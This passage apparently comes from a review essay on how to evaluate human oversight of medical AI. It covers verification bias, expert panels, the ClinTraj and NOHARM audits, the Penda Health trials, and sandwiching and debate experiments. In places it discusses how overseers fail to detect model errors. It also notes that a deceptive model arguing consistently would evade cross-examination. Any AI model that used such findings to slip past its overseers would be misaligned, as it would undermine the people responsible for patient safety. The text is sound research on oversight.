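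McDuff and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. Their physicians did not know the diagnosis, questioned a model about the case and were then scored against the confirmed answer. However, the physicians wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses and never had to accept or reject an argument, and the model never defended an assigned answer. The researchers also did not examine how far the physicians trusted what the model told them. Buckley and colleagues had physicians compare discussions written by an AI system with those of the original discussants. The physicians misidentified the source in 46 of 62 trials and generally rated the AI's discussions higher, but they scored the quality of the reasoning, the citations and how engaging the text was, and did not have to decide whether the diagnosis was right.

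## What patient outcomes can and cannot settle

A biopsy can show what disease a patient had, but an overseer of medical AI also has to judge what to do about it. The woman with the headache and the aching jaw turned out to have giant cell arteritis. Her doctor could have started steroids on the first day or waited a week for the biopsy result. If the doctor had waited and the woman had kept her sight, that wouldn't show that waiting was right, because the disease could have blinded her during that week.

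Anyone who scores an overseer's verdicts against medical records has to distinguish between what illness the patient had, what her doctor should have done, and what happened to her. The records usually show what happened to her but rarely what the doctor should have done, and even the diagnoses they contain are less complete than they look.

### Patients nobody tested

Suppose a program screens 1,000 patients for cancer and flags 200 of them. Doctors biopsy those 200 and find 50 cancers. Nobody biopsies the other 800, so the program flagged every cancer on record, and its sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) appears to be 100 per cent. Its true sensitivity depends on how many of the other 800 also have cancer, which can't be determined from the records. If 2 per cent do, the program missed 16 cancers, and its sensitivity is 50 out of 66, or 76 per cent. If 5 per cent do, its sensitivity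 is 56 per cent.

Biopsy results alone also exaggerate the rate of false alarms. The program flagged all 150 healthy patients who had a biopsy, which would suggest that it never clears a healthy person. At the 2 per cent rate, it cleared 784 of 934 healthy people.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised for machine learning in 2017. In both, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. Lakkaraju's main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a defendant is detained before trial, no one can observe whether he would have appeared in court if released.

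The rate of missed disease can be far above 2 per cent. Doctors often order a prostate biopsy only when a man's blood level of a protein called PSA is above 3 or 4 ng/ml. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial enrolled nearly 19,000 men with levels of 3 or less and, as *Beyond PSA* describes, recommended a biopsy after seven years to everyone not yet diagnosed with cancer. *Getting It Right* reports that more than half of the men found to have cancer in the placebo group had normal PSA levels and physical examinations throughout. In an analysis cited in *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men*, 15.2 per cent of men with a PSA below 4 had cancer. At that rate, the program in the example would have missed about 122 cancers and had a sensitivity of 29 per cent.

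However, only about 15 per cent of those men's cancers were higher-grade. Some prostate cancers grow slowly or not at all, so a man treated for one may seem to have been saved by treatment he didn't need. A biopsy can correctly show that he had cancer without showing whether finding it helped him. A negative biopsy is less reliable than a positive one. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a cadaver study in which 12-sample biopsies found only 36 to 53 per cent of all prostate cancers, but 80 per cent of the clinically significant ones.

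Statisticians can correct for missing biopsies if doctors biopsied at least some of the unflagged patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those 40 have cancer. The biopsy results alone give a sensitivity of 91 per cent. Scaling both groups up to full size gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, for a sensitivity of 57 per cent.

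But the corrected figure depends heavily on those five patients. It would be 69 per cent if the 40 biopsies had found three cancers, and 45 per cent if they had found eight. The paper's full title gives its conclusion, that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. More accurate models produce fewer false negatives, which makes the corrections less reliable. This simple correction is also valid only if the 40 patients are typical of the 400, but doctors probably chose many of them because something else looked wrong.

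Some studies use follow-up for patients who did not have the decisive reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had that test. The researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots if none came to light later, so they would probably have missed a small clot that dissolved by itself. These gaps are common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 diagnostic studies that found verification bias, the distortion such gaps can cause, in 54 per cent of them.

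If a model in an oversight experiment recommends a biopsy and the overseer agrees, but the patient's doctor never ordered one, the experimenters have no biopsy result to score the overseer's verdict against. If they drop all such cases, they keep only patients whose doctors already suspected something, and they learn nothing about how overseers perform when the model disagreed with the doctors about whether to test. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system on data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve.

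One partial remedy is to use the doctors' decisions to fill in missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments often fail even when researchers can see everything the decision-makers saw. If doctors never biopsy a certain kind of patient, for example, there are no similar patients with results to learn from. They propose filling in missing labels where experts decide consistently, so that a case experts would reliably clear is labeled clear. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but it also copies any mistakes they share into the labels.

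### The treatment the patient did not get

Testing everyone would still not show what would have happened under a different decision. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that an outcome is observed under only one of the possible decisions. If the woman with arteritis takes steroids and keeps her sight, nobody will find out whether she would have kept it without them. Randomised trials can show which treatment works better on average, and have found that some trusted treatments did harm, but they don't show how a particular patient would have done on the other treatment.

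The missing outcome is a particular problem after cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and doctors often withdraw life support from those they expect never to wake. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the forecast. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one American centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, where unrecorded limits on treatment may have contributed. If all 1,431 could have recovered, the share with a good outcome would rise from 26 to 86 per cent, a range too wide to be of much use for checking forecasts.

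A model trained to count these deaths as failures to recover would largely learn to predict when doctors stop treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction models on patients from the same research programme. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give quite different chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes were unknown. An overseer could not use outcome data to decide which of two such models to believe about these patients, for whom the advice matters most.

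### Luck

A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose one treatment cures 90 per cent of patients and another cures 70 per cent, and whether a patient responds to one has no bearing on whether they respond to the other. An overseer who always approves the better treatment will see it fail in 10 per cent of patients. The other treatment would have cured 70 per cent of those patients, or 7 per cent of all patients.

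Averaging over enough patients removes the effect of luck, but the number needed can be large. If a better decision raises the cure rate from 88 to 90 per cent, researchers need about 1,900 patients for each decision before the difference exceeds its margin of error. Most oversight experiments have far fewer cases.

People also find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment by asking 692 online participants to rate decisions in medical scenarios. Participants rated the same decision more favourably when it had turned out well. Experts should therefore grade an overseer's decisions before they learn what happened.

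### Panels as a substitute for outcomes

When no test or outcome can settle a diagnosis, researchers usually ask several experts to review the evidence. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, note that most conditions have no single error-free test, so a panel's opinion often serves as the diagnosis. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for diagnosis by expert panel, including the LEAD (longitudinal expert all data) method, in which the experts also use information from later in the patient's illness.

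Panels can judge treatment plans too. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played the patients in 60 consultations, so there were no outcomes to record. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses and plans instead.

But experts disagree. Elmer's group asked 38 international specialists to estimate what would have happened to the 1,431 patients if life support had continued. Three or four specialists heard each case by video, asked questions, and then independently rated the patient's chance of recovery on a seven-level scale, from no chance to more likely than not. The reviews took the experts 1,032 hours.

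In 36.2 per cent of cases, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1 per cent, a threshold that clinicians had identified as important in an earlier survey. In 15.9 per cent, every expert put it at 1 per cent or more. In the remaining 47.9 per cent, some experts were below the threshold and others were at or above it. That share falls to 26 per cent with a threshold of 5 per cent, and to 13 per cent with a threshold of 10 per cent. But the experts often disagreed about more than very small differences, since in 18.9 per cent of cases their highest and lowest estimates were at least three levels apart.

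When experts unknowingly reviewed a case again at least a year later, they typically gave the same answer. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from lasting differences between experts than from carelessness, and adding more experts would not necessarily remove it. Elmer and colleagues warn that if experts start from fundamentally different views, the average of their answers may be meaningless.

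Agreement wouldn't prove the experts right either. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and the experts gave most of them a better than even chance of recovery. However, those patients' files ran up to the day of discharge and may have contained signs of recovery. When a patient had died, the experts knew it, and they had trained in hospitals where such patients usually die after treatment stops. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as expert opinion and score them separately from the known outcomes, which would be sensible in oversight experiments too.

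### An audit of the decisions along the way

ClinTraj, the audit behind *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, is the most detailed use of expert ratings to judge AI decisions. Chen and colleagues used 300 cases to measure how often AI systems take unsafe steps on the way to a right diagnosis. The cases were 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 American cardiology admissions from the MIMIC-IV research database, and 108 teaching vignettes from the ASCENT benchmark.

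The researchers replayed each case in steps. At each step, they gave the system only its own earlier decisions and the results that doctors could have had by then, and never the doctors' opinions. The system then had to choose tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital. Seven systems worked on the Chinese cases and four on the others. The audit produced 1,289 trajectories, each of which is one system's series of decisions on one case.

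Each part of a decision received separate scores for clinical validity and potential harm, the latter from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The decision's overall score was the worst score of any part or omission. For a patient with chronic coronary disease, the guidance suggests a harm score of 2 or 3 for discharging the patient while the risk of a heart attack is unresolved, and 0 or 1 for delaying a review of preventive drugs. Chen's team called a decision potentially unsafe if its harm score was 2 or more.

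A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every decision. Ten people with clinical backgrounds, working in groups of three, then scored a sample of 300 trajectories containing 1,372 decisions. Three senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The researchers weighted this sample to estimate how clinicians would have scored all the trajectories, and the main results are these estimates.

On the Chinese hospital cases, 78.6 per cent of trajectories ended in an acceptable diagnosis. Of those, 55.2 per cent (plausible range 43 to 67 per cent) included at least one potentially unsafe decision, and 24.8 per cent included at least one that was clinically unacceptable. The equivalent share with a potentially unsafe decision was 76.2 per cent on the MIMIC-IV cases and 39.6 per cent on the vignettes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6 per cent of the time on the hospital cases, but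 35.2 per cent of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision.

A trajectory counts as unsafe after a single bad decision, so a longer stay gives the system more chances to make one. Of the individual decisions on the hospital cases, 23 to 29 per cent were potentially unsafe, with the highest rate just before discharge. The most common fault was failing to take an urgent action (42 per cent), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15 per cent). An overseer who checks only what the system proposes could easily miss an omission.

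Chen's team also showed that scoring by the final diagnosis can favour worse decisions. They gave the systems the complete record at every step and asked what to do at that point in the patient's stay. By the model judge's scoring, 90.9 per cent of these decisions named the final diagnosis, compared with 87.4 per cent when the evidence arrived in steps. But only 41.9 per cent were defensible on what anyone could have known at the time, compared with 69.7 per cent when the evidence arrived in steps.

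### What happened after a correction

A second audit tested how a system responds when someone tells it about a mistake. The researchers stopped each trajectory at its first serious error and let the same system continue from there under different conditions. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors and what followed, without knowing the condition.

| What the system received | Error fixed at the next step | New unsafe problem within two steps |
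|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| A rejection and a request to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| A correction with the problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejection alone was almost useless. This suggests that a verdict, which is all that many oversight experiments collect from the overseer, may do little by itself to improve a system's next decision. The wording of a correction hardly mattered, since the same content in ordinary prose fixed 72.6 per cent of errors.

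New and unrelated unsafe problems were 10.5 points more common after the detailed correction than after bare rejection, with a plausible range from 2 to 19. The detailed correction was still much better overall. It left 39.6 per cent of cases with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem within two steps. The figure for bare rejection was at most 15 per cent, the share of cases that had recovered by the next step.

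Chen and colleagues suggest that the system keeps following a correction after it has become outdated. Advice that suited the patient on Monday, for example, may be wrong after Tuesday's results. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21 per cent of the new problems after a correction and 13 per cent after a rejection. This gives the explanation some support, but most of the new problems were of other kinds. A corrected system may also change more of its plan, which gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

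The test measures what a correction can do once somebody has found the error, so it leaves open whether an overseer could find it. No human overseer took part. A model drafted the corrections from the judge's description of each error, and the judge knew the final diagnosis. Clinicians considered 72 per cent of the corrections fully valid. They judged only 84 of the 150 supposed errors to be real. On those 84, the advantage of a detailed correction over rejection was slightly larger, at 54 points, and the increase in new harm was about the same.

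### How far the raters agreed

The model judge rated half of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 per cent for the clinicians. Even when the model judge rated the harm severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The kappa between the judge and the clinicians' combined labels was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was unacceptable and 0.21 on whether it was potentially unsafe. The clinicians agreed with each other little better, scoring 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm on a similar measure covering the full scales. In HealthBench, too, a model matched doctors about as well as they matched each other, but this is less reassuring when the doctors barely agree.

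Agreement was even lower in a pilot study in which all ten raters judged the same 50 supposed errors. It was 0.28 on whether there was an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable. The 55.2 per cent therefore reflects one group's standard of safety. The three senior physicians who settled the disputes also co-wrote the paper and helped to write the criteria. Physicians at another hospital might have arrived at a quite different number.

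The audit can't show that the AI systems were more dangerous than doctors, because it did not assess the doctors' own decisions. It measures the harm a decision could foreseeably cause, and no patient received the care a system proposed. Two of the three sources cover only cardiology, and privacy rules barred the use of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the American records.

Selective labels affect the audit as well. Each case replays what happened, so if a system orders a scan that the patient's doctors never ordered, no result is available. The raters can still give the system credit for a sensible request, but it has to make its later decisions without the result, even if the scan would have revealed what the doctors missed.

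## What high stakes add to an experiment and what they prevent

An accuracy score counts a missed case of arteritis, which can blind the patient, the same as a follow-up visit booked a week later than ideal. Clinicians can rate how much harm each mistake could do, so a medical experiment can score an oversight protocol by harm as well as accuracy.

### Scoring by harm

The simplest such score is the expected harm per answer,

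H = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of an error of type i and sᵢ is its severity. *First, do NOHARM* counts a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. Suppose that under one protocol, overseers approve five wrong answers in every 100, all of them severe. The expected harm is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2. Under another protocol they approve ten wrong answers, all mild, and the expected harm is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1. The first protocol is more accurate, by 95 per cent to 90, but its expected harm is 12 times as high.

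The exact weights hardly matter here, because the first protocol is worse whenever a severe error counts more than twice as much as a mild one. They matter more in other comparisons. Three severe errors per 100 answers (0.72) are slightly better than ten moderate ones (0.80), but they would be worse if a severe error counted as 30. The NOHARM researchers chose their weights because nearby values ranked the AI systems in almost the same order. This stability isn't evidence that a severe error does three times the harm of a moderate one. Experimenters who use such a score should also publish the number of errors at each level, so readers can apply their own weights.

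Measuring harm also takes more data, because harm scores depend heavily on a few severe errors. If one protocol lets through severe errors in 5 per cent of answers and another in 3 per cent, researchers need about 740 answers from each for the difference to exceed its margin of error.

The scoring method affects what an overseer should do. Suppose that missing arteritis counts as 24 units of harm and giving unnecessary steroids counts as 8. An overseer who puts the probability of arteritis at p should approve steroids when 24p is greater than 8(1 − p), or when p is above 25 per cent. An overseer who is paid for each correct diagnosis should choose arteritis only when p is above 50 per cent. Experimenters who score by harm therefore have to tell overseers the weights in advance, or collect probabilities and apply the threshold themselves.

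### What the models leave out

The NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases based on the Stanford consultations, plus ten variants of each, which change details that shouldn't affect the advice. The cases come with 4,249 possible actions in total, and three physicians rated each one on a nine-point scale. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and the middle scores carry no harm rating. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

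In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and closer monitoring. The paper presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

An overseer can at least see a dangerous recommendation like this, but omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the potentially severe errors across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained a potentially severe error. The clinical tools, which search medical references before answering, did best.

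Most oversight experiments are poorly suited to studying omissions, because an overseer who chooses between two diagnoses can't notice a missing blood test. To measure how well a protocol catches omissions, experimenters would have to show overseers a whole management plan and ask what is missing.

The benchmark may overstate omissions, because its grading program often counts an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and because many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up. It may also understate them, because eight language models proposed the list of actions, which physicians then checked and merged, so the list may lack an important step that none of the models thought of. The researchers caution that their percentages describe this set of cases and are not rates of harm to real patients.

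The researchers included a hypothetical doctor who does nothing as a baseline. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the AI systems would. An overseer who rejects everything a model recommends is in effect doing nothing. A harm score that includes omissions would penalise this overseer, but an experiment that counts only the bad advice people accept would give them a perfect score.

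The same paper reports a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher if they covered the actions that experts wanted and avoided the ones they opposed, weighted by severity. Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, but they still did worse than many models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did.

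AI reviewers also reduced potential harm, particularly when the reviewer and the original model came from different companies. But the improvement depended on a strong model as the final reviewer, so it provides little evidence about weaker overseers.

Physicians' ratings are expensive, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models instead. The jury would do more than the automatic grader in NOHARM, a model that only decides whether an answer contains an action physicians have already rated. That grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78). Rating the harm itself is harder, and the model that did so in the ClinTraj audit labeled more than twice as many decisions unsafe as clinicians did.

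### Advice in working clinics

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool uses a language model to comment on a clinician's notes and plans.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The dates suggest that the records came from the first version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8 per cent), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. ClinTraj cites this result as evidence that human oversight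 can fail.

The tool also removed risks. In 118 encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version, compared with 67 harmful recommendations from the tool. These counts don't show whether the tool helped overall, because patients would have been worse off if the harmful recommendations were mostly severe and the removed risks mostly mild.

Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8 per cent, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. Either the tool had changed in the meantime or, perhaps more likely, the two groups had different standards.

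Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background of every visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits from early 2025 with and without it. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved AI rated a sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

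The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those in the group without it, a difference that chance could explain. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

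A more rigorous trial followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

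The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. So even in live care, researchers usually have to rely on physicians' opinions of what could have gone wrong. A cheaper approach is to check each patient straight away. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool at two clinics in Nigeria.

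The Kenyan trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. A panel of family physicians judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 716. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual mistake was presumably to ignore some or all of it. In the earlier records, from 2024, the worry was that clinicians accepted harmful advice. A protocol that only made clinicians more sceptical might have reduced that problem but led them to ignore more sound advice in the trial.

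### Why adversarial tests stay on paper

Although these studies tested tools that were meant to help, the trial still needed extensive safeguards. Patients gave written consent, and the officers could ignore any of the tool's suggestions. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend stopping the trial.

An ethics committee probably would not approve testing consultancy, in which a model argues for the wrong answer half the time, on real patients. Randomised trials are generally considered acceptable only when experts are unsure which group will do better, and experts would expect patients to do worse when their clinicians receive advice designed to be wrong. If clinicians accepted such advice as often as they accepted the harmful recommendations of 2024, 1,000 consultations would put about 290 wrong recommendations into patients' records. Warning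 the clinicians would protect some patients but also change the behaviour the experiment is trying to measure. Debate raises the same problem, because one side defends a wrong answer.

Experimenters therefore have to use vignettes or old records for these protocols. One possible compromise builds on the Penda tool's "shadow mode", in which the tool generated and stored advice for clinicians in the comparison group without showing it to anyone. Researchers could show this hidden advice, or a deliberately misleading version of it, to a separate overseer who has no contact with the patient. The cases would be new and as messy as real ones. However, the overseer's decisions would not affect the patient, and if the overseer spotted a real danger, the researchers would have to tell the clinic.

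Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe another drawback of working in such a closely regulated field. Developers who can't get access to real care train and test their systems on substitutes, which may leave out what matters. Their example is a cancer advice system based on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the developers from using patient records, so they trained the system on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended without doctors trusting the system enough to use it on patients. An oversight protocol tested only on tidy vignettes could disappoint in a similar way.

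### Overseers with something to lose

In experiments on vignettes, the overseers also have little at stake. A paid participant who approves the wrong treatment still receives the same fee and at worst loses a bonus. In one experiment with lay overseers, offering a bonus had no effect. Clinicians treating real patients might be more careful.

At Penda, patients' welfare was at stake from the start, but that was apparently not enough by itself to make clinicians act on the red alerts. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than clinicians who couldn't, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Slow software was partly to blame. The results improved substantially after Penda fixed the delays, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues.

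Personal consequences can also distort judgement. Doctors who fear complaints or lawsuits may order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves, which is known as defensive medicine. If fear of blame makes a missed case of arteritis feel three times as bad, its weight rises from 24 to 72 and the threshold for approving steroids falls from 25 to 10 per cent. More patients would then take steroids they don't need. An experimenter who saw only the final decisions might blame the protocol, even if it had given the overseer an accurate idea of the probability, which is another reason to collect probabilities.

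High stakes have clearly helped to fund research. The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan trial, and NOHARM had support from the US National Institutes of Health. Neither funder would probably support a study of how well people judge arguments about the constructed language Lojban. The money matters scientifically because it pays for physicians' time, and NOHARM alone needed 12,747 ratings. Severity ratings are also a scientific gain, but they are not unique to medicine, since software engineers grade security flaws by how much damage they could do. For experiments on debate and consultancy, the stakes seem to contribute more to funding and relevance than to the quality of the evidence, because the overseers judge written cases and risk nothing themselves.

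## Non-experts questioning a single model

The simplest way for a non-expert to oversee a model is to talk to it and decide whether to believe it. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, when Cotra's sandwiching proposal was still untested. They chose it as an obvious starting point and did not expect it to be enough for much more capable systems.

### The 2022 experiment

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people for the study. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The other five answered questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly stories, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole text. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a chat model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant, then a different 100 without it.

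| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model scored about ten points higher than the best result the researchers got from the model alone. For that result, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and a program picked the most promising attempt. On both tasks, people with the model scored about 18 points higher than the model did when it answered directly, which is the deference baseline here.

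These averages come from only four people per task. In each group of five, one person scored far higher unaided than the others (84 per cent on the exam questions and 89 per cent on the reading) and beat the model. The researchers excluded both people to satisfy the sandwiching condition, but they acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails.

All four people in a group answered the same questions. If they tended to get the same ones wrong, the 400 answers provide little more information than 100 would, and the margin of error on 75.4 per cent could be as large as eight points. The model's scores come from the full question sets, so part of the gap could also arise because the sampled questions were easier or harder than average.

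The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, to encourage them to try different tactics. This departs from the sandwiching design, but it seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about medicine in particular. MMLU includes medical subjects, so a random sample of 100 questions probably contained a few medical ones, but the paper does not list them or report a separate score for them.

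The participants' notes are still useful. People learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them too early. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the model's memory between questions to see whether it contradicted itself.

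This kind of cross-examination can fail. One question asked which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, the model rejected the hands-off style and the authoritarian style, each time praising leaders who involve the group. The participant reasonably found this consistency convincing and chose "democratic", but the model was repeating the same mistake, and the correct answer was "authoritarian".

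Participants were also too confident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right.

### What the participants already knew

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and found that more questioning was associated with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation. The reading task showed no such pattern.

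This doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm, because hard questions probably lead people both to send more messages and to make more mistakes. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the 2022 gains could come from people answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. With this strategy, a person and a model can do better together than either one alone, even if the person never detects a mistake in the model's reasoning.

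The published scores fit this explanation well. People alone scored 57.2 per cent on questions with four options. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they must have known about 43 per cent of the answers. The model alone was also right 57.2 per cent of the time. If people gave the answers they knew and copied the model on the rest, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76 per cent, which is close to the actual 75.4 per cent.

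The calculation probably overestimates the strategy's score, because it assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does no worse on the questions people find hard. Questioning the model may therefore have helped. For the reading task, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, but participants actually scored 76.8. The difference may be chance, since there were so few participants, but it may also be because people could search the text to check the model's quotations.

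A gain that depends on the overseer's own knowledge shrinks as models improve and disappears once the model knows everything the overseer knows. In medicine, a lay overseer has little knowledge to contribute.

### A model that is right three times out of four

To reduce this advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about. They recruited 192 members of the public through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each one four two-option questions, one each on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban. The researchers had already asked the model, GPT-3.5, every question directly, and they gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had not.

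Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They first gave a probability for each option without help. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, with a list of the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022, and gave new probabilities. They could not search the web. The typical participant spent about seven minutes on each question.

Accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversations to 71 per cent afterwards. This was still below the deference baseline of 75 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that people with the model would beat the model alone, as had happened in 2022.

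The 192 of 768 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong are more revealing. Participants got 72 of these right (37.5 per cent), and the researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model argued for the right answer this time, so the participant only had to agree. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one used an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing useful from the model.

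That leaves 40 cases in which someone caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. By this stricter count, participants detected about one in five of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this skill would carry over to stronger models. A competently deceptive model would not contradict itself, and neither would one that is mistaken but consistent, like the model in the question about leadership.

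Half of the participants read two short arguments by the model, one for each option, before they questioned it. This is close to a one-round debate, except that participants could then talk to the model freely. This group's accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group did clearly better when the model's original answer was wrong, and the researchers saw no matching loss when it was right. If there was no loss, the four-point overall gain implies a gain of about 16 points on the questions the model got wrong, because those made up a quarter of the total.

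This result deserves some caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. A plausible explanation is that people who had read both arguments were harder to convince because they had seen a case for the alternative. The odds they gave the model's answer rose about threefold during the task, compared with fivefold for the other group. However, the model was right three times out of four, so trusting it usually helped, and the people who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence.

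The study offers only a weak test of whether money makes overseers more careful. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but it depended on whether GPT-3.5 gained at least ten points on 72 similar questions by imitating their way of questioning, not on their own accuracy. Nobody earned it. The best participant, whose conversations were unusually long, raised the model's score from 75 to 84.9 per cent, apparently by giving it more chances to revise its answers.

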